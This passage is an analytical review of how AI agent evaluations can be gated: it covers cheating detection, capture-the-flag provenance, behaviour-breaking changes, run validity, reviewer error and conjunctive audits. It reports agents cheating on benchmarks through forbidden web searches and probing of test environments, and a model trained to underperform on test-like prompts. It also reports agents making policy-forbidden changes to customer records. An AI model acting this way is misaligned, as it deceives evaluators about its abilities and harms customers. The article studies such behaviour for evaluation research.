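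In every row, counting cheating as failure in the unwarned runs gives a lower score than the models earned without cheating after either warning. Opus 4.8 is the extreme case. With no warning, it cheated on 15 of the 23 tasks and solved the other 8, but after the standard warning it solved 20 without cheating. It had evidently searched for many answers that it could have worked out. Discarding its cheating runs gives a score of 100%, which is too high and is based on only eight tasks.

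Each model attempted each task once per condition. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks (17 points) by chance, so most of the individual comparisons are rough. Some "clean" solves may also come from memory, since the solutions are public. Even so, a rise of 8 to 10 points across all models suggests METR's 11.3 hours could understate what Sol can do honestly. The rise doesn't show by how much, because METR's tasks are different and Sol might respond differently to a warning.

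The warnings reduced cheating but did not end it. Cheated passes fell from 78 to 30 under the standard warning and to 11 under the severe one, with eight models still producing at least one. Runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents probed the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Warnings are easy to add, but closing the loopholes is safer. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and lets agents in its cyber tests install software and visit only approved sites.

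### Where the answer came from

A trajectory can also show whether the agent earned a particular answer. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench. Its method finds the step where each flag first appeared and checks whether the agent had already carried out a real attack on the target.

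Of 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% followed such an attack. Human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out another 10.9% in its reasoning. The other 16.2% had neither kind of support. In 151 of these unsupported cases, the flag was exposed where the agent could read it, and only 17 involved memory or outside sources, so better task design would have prevented far more of them than blocking the internet. But Kouremetis and colleagues found that web search was involved in 161 of the 167 cheating runs that had no warning. Much of the difference is probably because their agents had dedicated search tools and the researchers judged searches by their purpose.

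The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench, so a correction based on one benchmark would be badly wrong for another. Requiring evidence of an attack lowered every model's score by 17–23% and changed the models' order. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.60.

Milner and colleagues looked for a simpler gate but didn't find one. A keyword check on the command that produced the flag picked out 29.0% of the unsupported cases, but also 28.2% of those with a real attack. The same command can be legitimate analysis or a way to read an exposed answer, depending on what the agent did before it.

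### Whether the rest of the program still works

An agent can also do what the grader rewards and cause damage that the grader doesn't look for. *SWE-Prometheus* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to make real software repositories easier to test, maintain and reuse. It scores the improvement as a share of the room for improvement. Before using the score, Wu and colleagues run a set of tests that passed on the original program. If any test fails after the agent's changes, they label the run broken and exclude it from the average improvement. They call this a behaviour gate, though it checks whether old behaviour has survived rather than whether new behaviour has appeared.

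They also tested the gates by deliberately introducing faults into the programs. Of the 60 repositories, 24 had gates that detected the faults, 27 had gates that were blind to them, three had vacuous gates and six had no gates. Agents appeared to break 13% of programs under the gates that detected faults, 8% under the blind ones and 0% under the vacuous ones. The agents' improvement scores hardly differed between these groups, so the lower rates under the weaker gates are more likely due to missed breakages than to more careful agents.

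The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, though. With ten models, the first two groups contain about 240 and 270 runs. Even if every run were independent, the difference between 13% and 8% would have a z-score of only about 1.8, and runs on the same repository are not independent. The vacuous group has only about 30 runs, so a true breakage rate of nearly 10% could produce no breakages by chance. A cleaner test would apply a strong and a weak gate to the same runs.

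Wu and colleagues found the same order of models with the gate on and off. Switching it off changed each model's median score by at most 0.021, because broken runs tended to score near or below the model's average. But the gate discards broken runs when on and accepts their scores when off, so neither setting penalises a model for breaking programs. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash both averaged 0.576 on their unbroken runs, but Kimi broke 1 of 22 programs and GLM broke 5. If a broken run scores zero, Kimi gets 0.550 and GLM 0.445. If it scores −1, they get 0.504 and 0.218, and the order of the other models also changes substantially.

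As a shortcut baseline for the benchmark, Wu and colleagues wrote a fixed set of files that can be added to any repository without reading it, including a test that always passes. This template averaged 0.272 on ten repositories, higher than two of the agents. Only Kimi and GLM clearly beat the better of two such templates on most of the ten. For the other models, a positive score isn't good evidence that they diagnosed what a particular repository needed. Unchanged repositories scored close to zero on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.073, so small gains over the template may also be noise.

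### Deciding which runs count

Sometimes a run fails because of the test environment rather than the agent. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in office software whose records change partway through a task. In one task, the agent sees the location of a clinic appointment, and the location changes before the agent books. If the software makes the change too early, the agent never sees the old location, so the run can't show whether it copes with outdated information, and the right verdict is "not testable".

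Kadu and colleagues fix the rules for valid runs before the agents start. They score the booking only after checking that the change happened at the right moment and that the agent received the screens it was supposed to. A valid run still counts as a failure if the agent uses up its allowed actions. Before testing any model, they also check that a scripted agent can complete each task after the change.

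These checks make a score of zero informative. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 clinic tasks when the final screen showed nothing extra, in 2 when it included a reminder to check the original record, and in 15 when it showed the new location. The record was available throughout, so the low scores reflect the agent's behaviour. The same model handled 10 of 10 insurance claims correctly unaided when a payment limit changed, so its clinic result would have been a poor floor for the insurance task.

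Fixed rules also prevent a bias that arises when evaluators look for technical faults only after disappointing results. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs, and a harmless glitch occurs in 10 of the passes and 10 of the failures. An evaluator who checks only the failures will find 10 with the glitch and repeat them. About 5 will pass, which raises the score to about 55%. If she had repeated all 20 affected runs, about 10 would have passed and the score would have stayed at about 50%. She can avoid the bias by applying the same validity check to every run before she knows its outcome.

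### Sound work that fails the test

Graders can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that could reject a correct repair. That is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose suspicious problems.

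False rejections of this kind matter most for the strongest models. A model that solves 40% of the problems has many real failures, but one that solves 80% may have few, with flawed tests causing the rest. Flawed tests can also favour the wrong model. If a test checks for a detail missing from the problem description, a model that remembers the original fix can pass while one that solves the problem honestly fails, so a pass may be more suspicious than a failure, as with impossible coding tasks.

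A gate on the trajectory can go wrong in the same way. A rule that accepts only visible attacks would have rejected the 10.9% of flags that agents had worked out in their reasoning. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench told agents not to look up more details about a flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download and study the software's source code. An agent that studied the code would have broken the rule while working as a human expert would. When CAISI rewrote the instructions to forbid only what it meant to forbid, its reviewer also raised fewer false alarms.

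### How often reviewers are wrong

Most of these gates rely on a language model to read trajectories, and its verdicts can be consistent without being correct. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 conversations in which agents handled requests to an airline or a shop and could change customers' records. A model judge that reviewed each conversation twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which checks the final state of the records, only 56.2% of the time.

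Some of that disagreement arises because the two methods look at different things. A clearer test comes from 120 conversations that two people labelled independently. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a non-cancellable booking. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what Im gave it to read. These conversations could end politely, with the customer satisfied, so they looked like good service. Kadu and colleagues tested their own checks differently, by corrupting the records of runs and counting how many corrupted records the checks caught.

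| Reviewer | Bad runs | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Im's standard judge | 11 | 0 or 1 |
| Im's strongest judge | 11 | 5 |
| Im's strongest judge, given the policy | 11 | 11 |
| Im's simple rule | 11 | 11 |
| EnvOS, corruptions designed from its own rules | 26 | 26 |
| EnvOS, corruptions made by outsiders | 39 | 25 |
| Simple log checks on the same outside set | 39 | 4 |

A high catch rate alone can be misleading. When given the policy, Im's strongest judge caught every forbidden change, but it also marked as failures most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly. The simple rule uses no model and checks only whether the agent made a change when the task called for one, and made none when it didn't. It needs an answer key, which a live service doesn't have, and it would miss an agent that made the wrong change when some change was due. For EnvOS, the drop from 26 out of 26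 to 25 out of 39 suggests that faults planted by a second team are a harder test, as with planted shortcuts.

Milner and colleagues also checked the verdicts on capture-the-flag runs by asking security researchers to judge 92 runs again without seeing the first verdict. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an agent had earned its flag and 86.7% of the verdicts that it had not shown a real attack. These percentages fit 58 of 62 and 26 of 30, and with so few runs the second rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%. Errors in the two directions partly cancel out, so applying both rates to all the recovered flags would lower the share with a real attack behind them only from 73% to about 70%. An individual agent could still lose credit for a flag it earned. The human verdicts aren't certain either, because reviewers can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut on very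 easy challenges, as Milner and colleagues acknowledge.

Long trajectories are especially hard to review. Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their judge missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and their average transcript had about 111. They added a program that searches for suspicious commands, had the judge recheck cases where the two disagreed, and sent unresolved cases to a person. They did not measure the error rate of the whole procedure, so their 37.1% figure has an unknown amount of error in addition to sampling error.

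CAISI got better results when it gave its AI reviewers the intended solution, told them whether the agent had passed, and combined the verdicts of several models. It started with reviewers that flagged too much and had people check the flags. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes later work with the UK AI Security Institute on designing and validating tools for this kind of review.

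How much human checking a gate needs depends on how common cheating is among the passes. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of cheated passes and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 10 of 1,000 passes were cheated, it would flag 9 cheated runs and about 50 honest ones. A gate that rejected every flagged run would then throw out more than five honest runs for each cheated one. If 370 of the 1,000 were cheated, the same reviewer would flag 333 cheated runs and about 32 honest ones, and the 37 cheated runs it missed would be a larger problem than the false flags. In the first case, a person should check the flagged runs before the gate rejects them, but in the second she would do better to check a sample of the runs that the reviewer passed.

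## Audits that apply several gates at once

A result can go wrong in more than one way, so an evaluator may need more than one gate. For example, a score might beat its shortcut baseline but drop on new questions. The strictest way to combine gates is a conjunctive rule, which requires a result to pass every gate. Averaging is less strict. Suppose a result scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.20 on four checks, each with a threshold of 0.60. Its average of 0.75 is above the threshold, but it fails a conjunctive rule because of the fourth check.

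An audit that requires a result to pass every gate can reject more sound results than any single gate would. If four independent gates each wrongly reject 5% of sound results, together they reject 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The total could be as low as 5% if all four gates reject the same results, or as high as 20% if they never overlap. The total can be much higher when tests are small. If four independent gates each pass 80% of sound results, only 41% of sound results pass all four.

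The protection against false acceptance is also weaker than it looks. A result that is flawed in every respect has almost no chance of passing four independent gates, but many bad results have only one flaw, such as a cue that works equally well on old and new questions. Three of the gates will rightly pass such a result, so only the fourth can reject it. If that gate wrongly accepts 5% of such results, the whole rule does too.

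The more methods an audit tests, the more likely it is that a worthless one will pass by chance. If 46 worthless methods are each tested with one gate that has a 5% false-acceptance rate, 2.3 of them will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is about 91%.

### Four gates for one claim

In *Acceptance Cards*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) apply a conjunctive rule to training methods meant to make a model behave the same way in tests and in ordinary use. They first create the problem by training Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open-weight model, to answer multiple-choice questions less accurately when the prompt reads like a test. The installed gap is accuracy under ordinary prompts minus accuracy under test-like ones. A defence is a change to the training that shrinks this gap, and its floor is the same training without the change.

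The table shows the four gates and the results for two defences. AC-AdamW limits changes to the model's most sensitive neurons, and SafeLoRA, published in 2024, steers changes towards directions associated with safety.

| Gate | Rule for passing | AC-AdamW | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The whole 95% interval for the change in the gap is below zero | Pass (−27.3 to −4.6 points) | Fail (−16.0 to +6.3) |
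| Fresh subjects | The gap shrinks by more than two standard errors on questions from new subjects | Fail (5.2 points, needs 7.4) | Fail (2.7, needs 4.1) |
| Mechanism | The change to the weights matches the kind of method claimed | Pass | Fail |
| Transfer | The gap shrinks by a similar number of points on a second task | Undefined | Fail (30.0 points against 2.7) |

For the reliability gate, Konrad and colleagues ask AC-AdamW's model 48 questions in 20 wordings each, for 960 answers in total. They calculate the interval by resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to agree. Resampling single answers would make the interval less than half as wide and could turn a failure into a pass. For the fresh-subjects gate, they use 300 new questions and calculate the standard error in two ways, and the reduction has to pass with both.

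The mechanism gate looks at the weights. Konrad and colleagues measure how far training moved them in the direction that would teach the gap (α_A) and in the direction that would teach the right answers (α_T), then take the ratio:

ρ = |α_A| / |α_T|

A method claimed to block the gap specifically must have a ratio below 0.6, while one claimed only to restrain learning in general must have a ratio of 0.6 or more. Ordinary training with no defence has a ratio of 0.891, so a method of the second kind can pass this gate even if it has no effect. AC-AdamW's pass, with a ratio of 0.939, is therefore very weak evidence for it. SafeLoRA had a ratio of 0.891 and failed because Konrad and colleagues class it as the first kind. They acknowledge that its creators don't use that label, and that it would pass if classed as the second kind.

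The second task for the transfer gate is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user. The gate is undefined for AC-AdamW because the undefended model got every test-like sycophancy question wrong, and the gaps can't be meaningfully compared when that score is zero. Konrad and colleagues did score SafeLoRA on sycophancy, though both comparisons appear to use the same first and second tasks.

Every combination of a method and its settings gets one of four labels:

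- **Full-card pass:** all four gates return a strict pass.
- **Near miss:** some gates return a pass, but at least one required pass is lacking.
- **Missing evidence:** nobody ran a required test.
- **Undefined:** the base can't support the test, which corresponds to "not testable".

Missing or undefined evidence does not count as a pass. If it did, a developer could improve a method's verdict by leaving out the test the method was most likely to fail.

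### What the zero means

None of the 46 combinations, or cells, got a full-card pass, and loosening the thresholds one at a time didn't change that. But six of the cells are undefended baselines, and Konrad and colleagues have reliability results for only 14 (they also give the number as 15). SafeLoRA is the only cell with a verdict on all four gates, so the audit shows that one method failed in full and that the evidence for the others is incomplete. Nearly all the evidence comes from one model with 2 billion parameters, with only spot checks on three others.

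AC-AdamW came closest to passing, and its failure on fresh subjects is not strong evidence against it. The standard error there was about 3.7 points, so a method that truly cut the gap by 5.2 points would clear the required 7.4 only about 28% of the time. For such a method to pass 80% of the time, the gate would need roughly 1,200 questions, four times as many. Konrad and colleagues conclude that the defence works mainly on the topics it was trained on, because it cut the gap by 15.6 points on the original 48 questions and by only 5.2 on fresh subjects. They may be right, but both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them has a z of only about 1.5.

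The drop in accuracy is a better reason for doubt. On the original questions, AC-AdamW lowered accuracy under ordinary prompts by 11.9 points, from 52.9% to 41.0%. Since the gap shrank by 15.6 points, accuracy under test-like prompts can have risen by only 3.7 points. About three quarters of the reduction in the gap therefore came from lower accuracy under ordinary prompts. Konrad and colleagues report this drop beside the gates but don't include it in the rule, so a method that made the model equally bad under both kinds of prompt could pass the first two gates. A fifth gate on accuracy would prevent this, and they suggest that users may want to add one.

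The least precise test can decide a conjunctive verdict. Another method, Attack-Aware, for example, tries to block the gap specifically. One version cut the gap by 8.3 points on the fresh questions, passing that gate and the mechanism gate. But it failed the reliability gate, where its interval ran from a fall of 27.1 points to a rise of 9.4. With an interval that wide, a method that truly cuts the gap by 8.3 points would pass only about one time in seven. The larger set of fresh questions gives better evidence, but under a conjunctive rule, passing on it doesn't offset a failure on the smaller set.

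### Faults in the audit itself

An audit can also reach the wrong verdict because its software doesn't do what its designers think. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the faults they found while testing five safety benchmarks with two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral. Their audit edits each item in three ways, by changing the format, rewording the text, or altering the attribute that the benchmark is about, such as whether a statement is toxic. It then divides the average effect of the third kind of edit by the larger effect of the other two, or by 0.01 if both are smaller than that. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the model responds to the substance more than to the surface.

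They group the faults into five failure modes:

- **Edits that do nothing.** On two benchmarks, changes to the option labels never reached the prompt that the model saw. Li and colleagues had repaired one file, but the scorer used another.
- **Answers the scorer can't read.** A text-matching rule could read only 44% of Qwen's answers on TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong.
- **Scoring that departs from the benchmark's rules.** Mistral scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping, which looks like near-perfect fairness. The software had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer.
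- **Broken pairing.** The software resampled the original and edited items separately, which distorts the margin of error.
- **A ratio that doesn't suit the benchmark.** On BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model should give the same answer when the person's group changes. Its ratio would be close to zero, which also looks like the result of a broken test.

The third failure mode includes a fault that Li and colleagues introduced during a repair. Their new scorer for ToxiGen, a test of toxicity detection, looked for two words among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither word appeared, so the scorer fell back on the more common label. The format and rewording effects became exactly zero, while the remaining effect was 0.2 because the correct labels had changed. The formula then gave a ratio of 20, which looks like excellent evidence but provides almost none. Li and colleagues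 found the fault only by inspecting the probabilities behind the scores. Across all the repairs, seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark changed verdict.

Li and colleagues turn these lessons into six checks, all of which a result must pass before it counts as confirmatory.

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| G1: the edits reach the scorer | Fewer than 20% leave the scored prompt unchanged, and a text-matching scorer can read at least 95% of answers |
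| G2: the model can do the task | Its original score beats a trivial baseline by at least two standard errors |
| G3: the ratio is meaningful | The larger of the format and rewording effects is at least 0.02 |
| G4: the uncertainty is paired | Resampling keeps each item together with its edits |
| G5: the benchmark's type is stated | A label says whether the third kind of edit should change the answer |
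| G6: repairs get their own tests | Someone inspects the scorer's output, and a test fails on the old fault |

A result can have several problems, but Li and colleagues give it one main status, the first that applies in a fixed order. They put numerical failures ahead of doubts about the scorer or the type of benchmark because they consider a failed check the most useful thing to report. The last column below shows how their results would change if those doubts came first.

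| Status, in their order | Results | Results if doubts came first |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible: edits don't reach the scorer | 2 | 2 |
| Failed G2, G3 or G4 | 2 | 0 |
| Scorer not validated | 3 | 4 |
| Ineligible: ratio doesn't suit the benchmark | 1 | 2 |
| Exploratory | 2 | 2 |
| Confirmatory | 0 | 0 |

Mistral's result gives some support to the second order. Mistral scored 0.565 on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and failed G2 because this is too close to 0.50. The scorer detects refusals using ten text patterns, and nobody has checked how many refusals it misses. The low score might therefore come from the scorer, in which case "failed" would wrongly attribute it to Mistral.

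No result could have been confirmatory, because Li and colleagues had proposed G5 and G6 but not yet put them into practice. They acknowledge that the zero is procedural. They also dropped a planned human check that would have helped to show whether scores moved in the right direction when an edit changed the substance. Following their preregistered plan for that case, they renamed the "Construct Sensitivity Ratio" the "Contrast Selectivity Ratio" and withdrew every claim about construct validity that depended on the human check. They still make the narrower claim that one kind of edit had a larger effect than the others.

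The two exploratory results, both on TruthfulQA, show why the check mattered. The models answered about half of the original items correctly, and the average effect of altering the substance was exactly 1.000 for both. Every edit must therefore have turned a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. Real models are very unlikely to do this across 200 items without exception, but it would happen automatically if their answers stayed the same and the software reversed the marking. Li and colleagues list a reversal of this kind among the faults they repaired, so some of it may have survived. Comparing the raw answers before and after the edit, as G6 requires after a repair, would show whether it did.

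### Admitting questions one at a time

Evaluators can also apply a conjunctive rule to individual questions. *FactoryBench* (2026) contains 69,691 questions about sensor readings from industrial robots, such as which fault is present or what a reading will be a moment later. A robotics expert answered 102 of them and released a written derivation and working code for each.

A question could enter this set only if its wording matched the output of the benchmark's question generator and it had no known unfixed shortcut. The first condition excluded questions that someone had written or improved by hand. If the reviewers had repaired a defect, a second solver had to reach the stored answer from the corrected question without seeing that answer.

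The blind solution is a sensible guard against the kind of faulty repair that Li and colleagues describe, but it covers only part of the set. Of the 67 graded questions at the two easier levels, 20 have a blind verdict, and 19 of those matched. With so few verdicts, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 75%. A question can also meet the condition on shortcuts because no reviewer examined it closely. As *FactoryBench* acknowledges, the rule provides assurance only for these 102 questions, about 0.15% of the benchmark.

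As a broader check, an early version of the study replaced the sensor readings in 400 questions with random noise. On questions about what would have happened under different conditions, four models' scores fell by 8 to 18 points, so the models had been using the readings. On the easiest level, scores changed by between −0.8 and +4.0 points, but the right verdict there is "not testable" because the models had almost no above-chance accuracy to lose. With the real readings, they had scored between 15.7 points below chance and 2.8 points above it. *FactoryBench* instead treats the small changes as a sign that the wording and the remaining labels may give away many of the answers.

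### Gates that depend on one another

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* writes its conjunctive rule, called L-PACT, as a product:

G = g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × g₄ × c × r

Each term is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so one failure makes the product zero. The first gate tests whether features from a language model predict brain activity better than the controls do. The second tests whether the model's relations to different parts of the brain resemble the relations those parts have with one another. The third tests whether removing one language feature, such as how surprising each word is, worsens the matching prediction most. The fourth compares the result with how well brain recordings agree with one another. The last two test whether the result remains after the controls are applied and whether it replicates.

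Under the full rule, none of the 146 final results passed any of the four gates. Many results would have counted as successes under looser rules. Of 414 predictions, 196 beat a baseline of nuisance variables, and 1,224 of 2,304 comparisons between model and brain patterns showed a positive similarity, though that is 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Those four zeros are not independent evidence. The third gate requires a result to have passed the first, so all 4,320 of its comparisons failed because no prediction had succeeded. The controls also enter the product twice, once inside the first gate and once as a separate term. One overly strict control can therefore make several gates fail together, so the arithmetic for independent gates doesn't apply.

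The first gate may be that strict. Real features outperformed all eight kinds of control, such as features in shuffled order, in none of the 196 cases that beat the nuisance baseline. If they were no better or worse than the controls, they would have come first in about one case in nine, or about 22 cases. The cases share recordings and models, so the result could be chance, but some controls might predict brain activity systematically better than the real features. The study acknowledges that its controls may absorb some genuine language-related activity and that a rule requiring every condition to be met can turn partial evidence into a negative verdict.

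L-PACT includes a planted signal, a simulation with all the required structure built in, which passes all four gates and so shows that a pass is possible. A harder test treats one brain recording as if it were the model and compares it with another on two of the gates. Recordings from the Brain Treebank dataset passed in 9 of 9 summaries, and those from Podcast ECoG in 0 of 9. Since even brain recordings failed on the Podcast data, a language model's failure there is weak evidence about the model. The two datasets supply only 12 of the 146 final results, so this control is of little help in interpreting the other 134.

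### A standard that nothing passes

Strict rules of this kind are partly a response to loose habits in the field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences for how benchmark designers handle construct validity (whether a test measures what it claims to). It describes a pressing need for shared standards and offers designers a checklist. A checklist is easier to adopt than a rule that requires passing every gate, because it doesn't reject anything by itself. Konrad and colleagues say their standard is stricter than common reporting practice, and they justify this by the strength of the claim it protects.

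One objection to the full card is that a standard nothing passes can't tell good work from bad. Konrad and colleagues reply that failing it doesn't make a result worthless, because researchers can still report the one or two gates a method passes, as long as they don't claim the rest. This reply works well for readers who check the separate verdicts. AC-AdamW, Attack-Aware and SafeLoRA all fail the full card, but in different places, and a developer could learn from each pattern what to test next.

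The summary label loses most of the information in the four verdicts. A method can count as a near miss after passing only some of the gates, which is fewer than "near" suggests. Ordinary training with no defence passes the mechanism gate, so it would count as a near miss if its developer described it as a method of general restraint. Publishing the four verdicts without an overall label would be more informative.

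The reply also leaves open whether a good method could pass. Konrad and colleagues argue that one could in principle, and they tested their software on an invented card that satisfies every gate, to confirm that it returns a pass. This shows that the software works, but not that the rule would accept a real success. Their measurements suggest that it might not. The undefended model's gap was 31.2 points on the first task and 52.5 on the second. A perfect defence would remove both gaps, so the two reductions would differ by 21.3 points. The transfer gate allows a difference of about 10, so it would reject a perfect defence for helping more on the second task. SafeLoRA failed the same rule with reductions of 2.7 points on the first task and 30.0 on the new one.

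Comparing the share of each gap that a method removes would fix this case, since a perfect defence removes 100% of both. Konrad and colleagues could test the revised rule on a model that never had the gap installed. That model should pass the reliability, fresh-subjects and transfer gates, so a failure on any of them would mean the gate is faulty.
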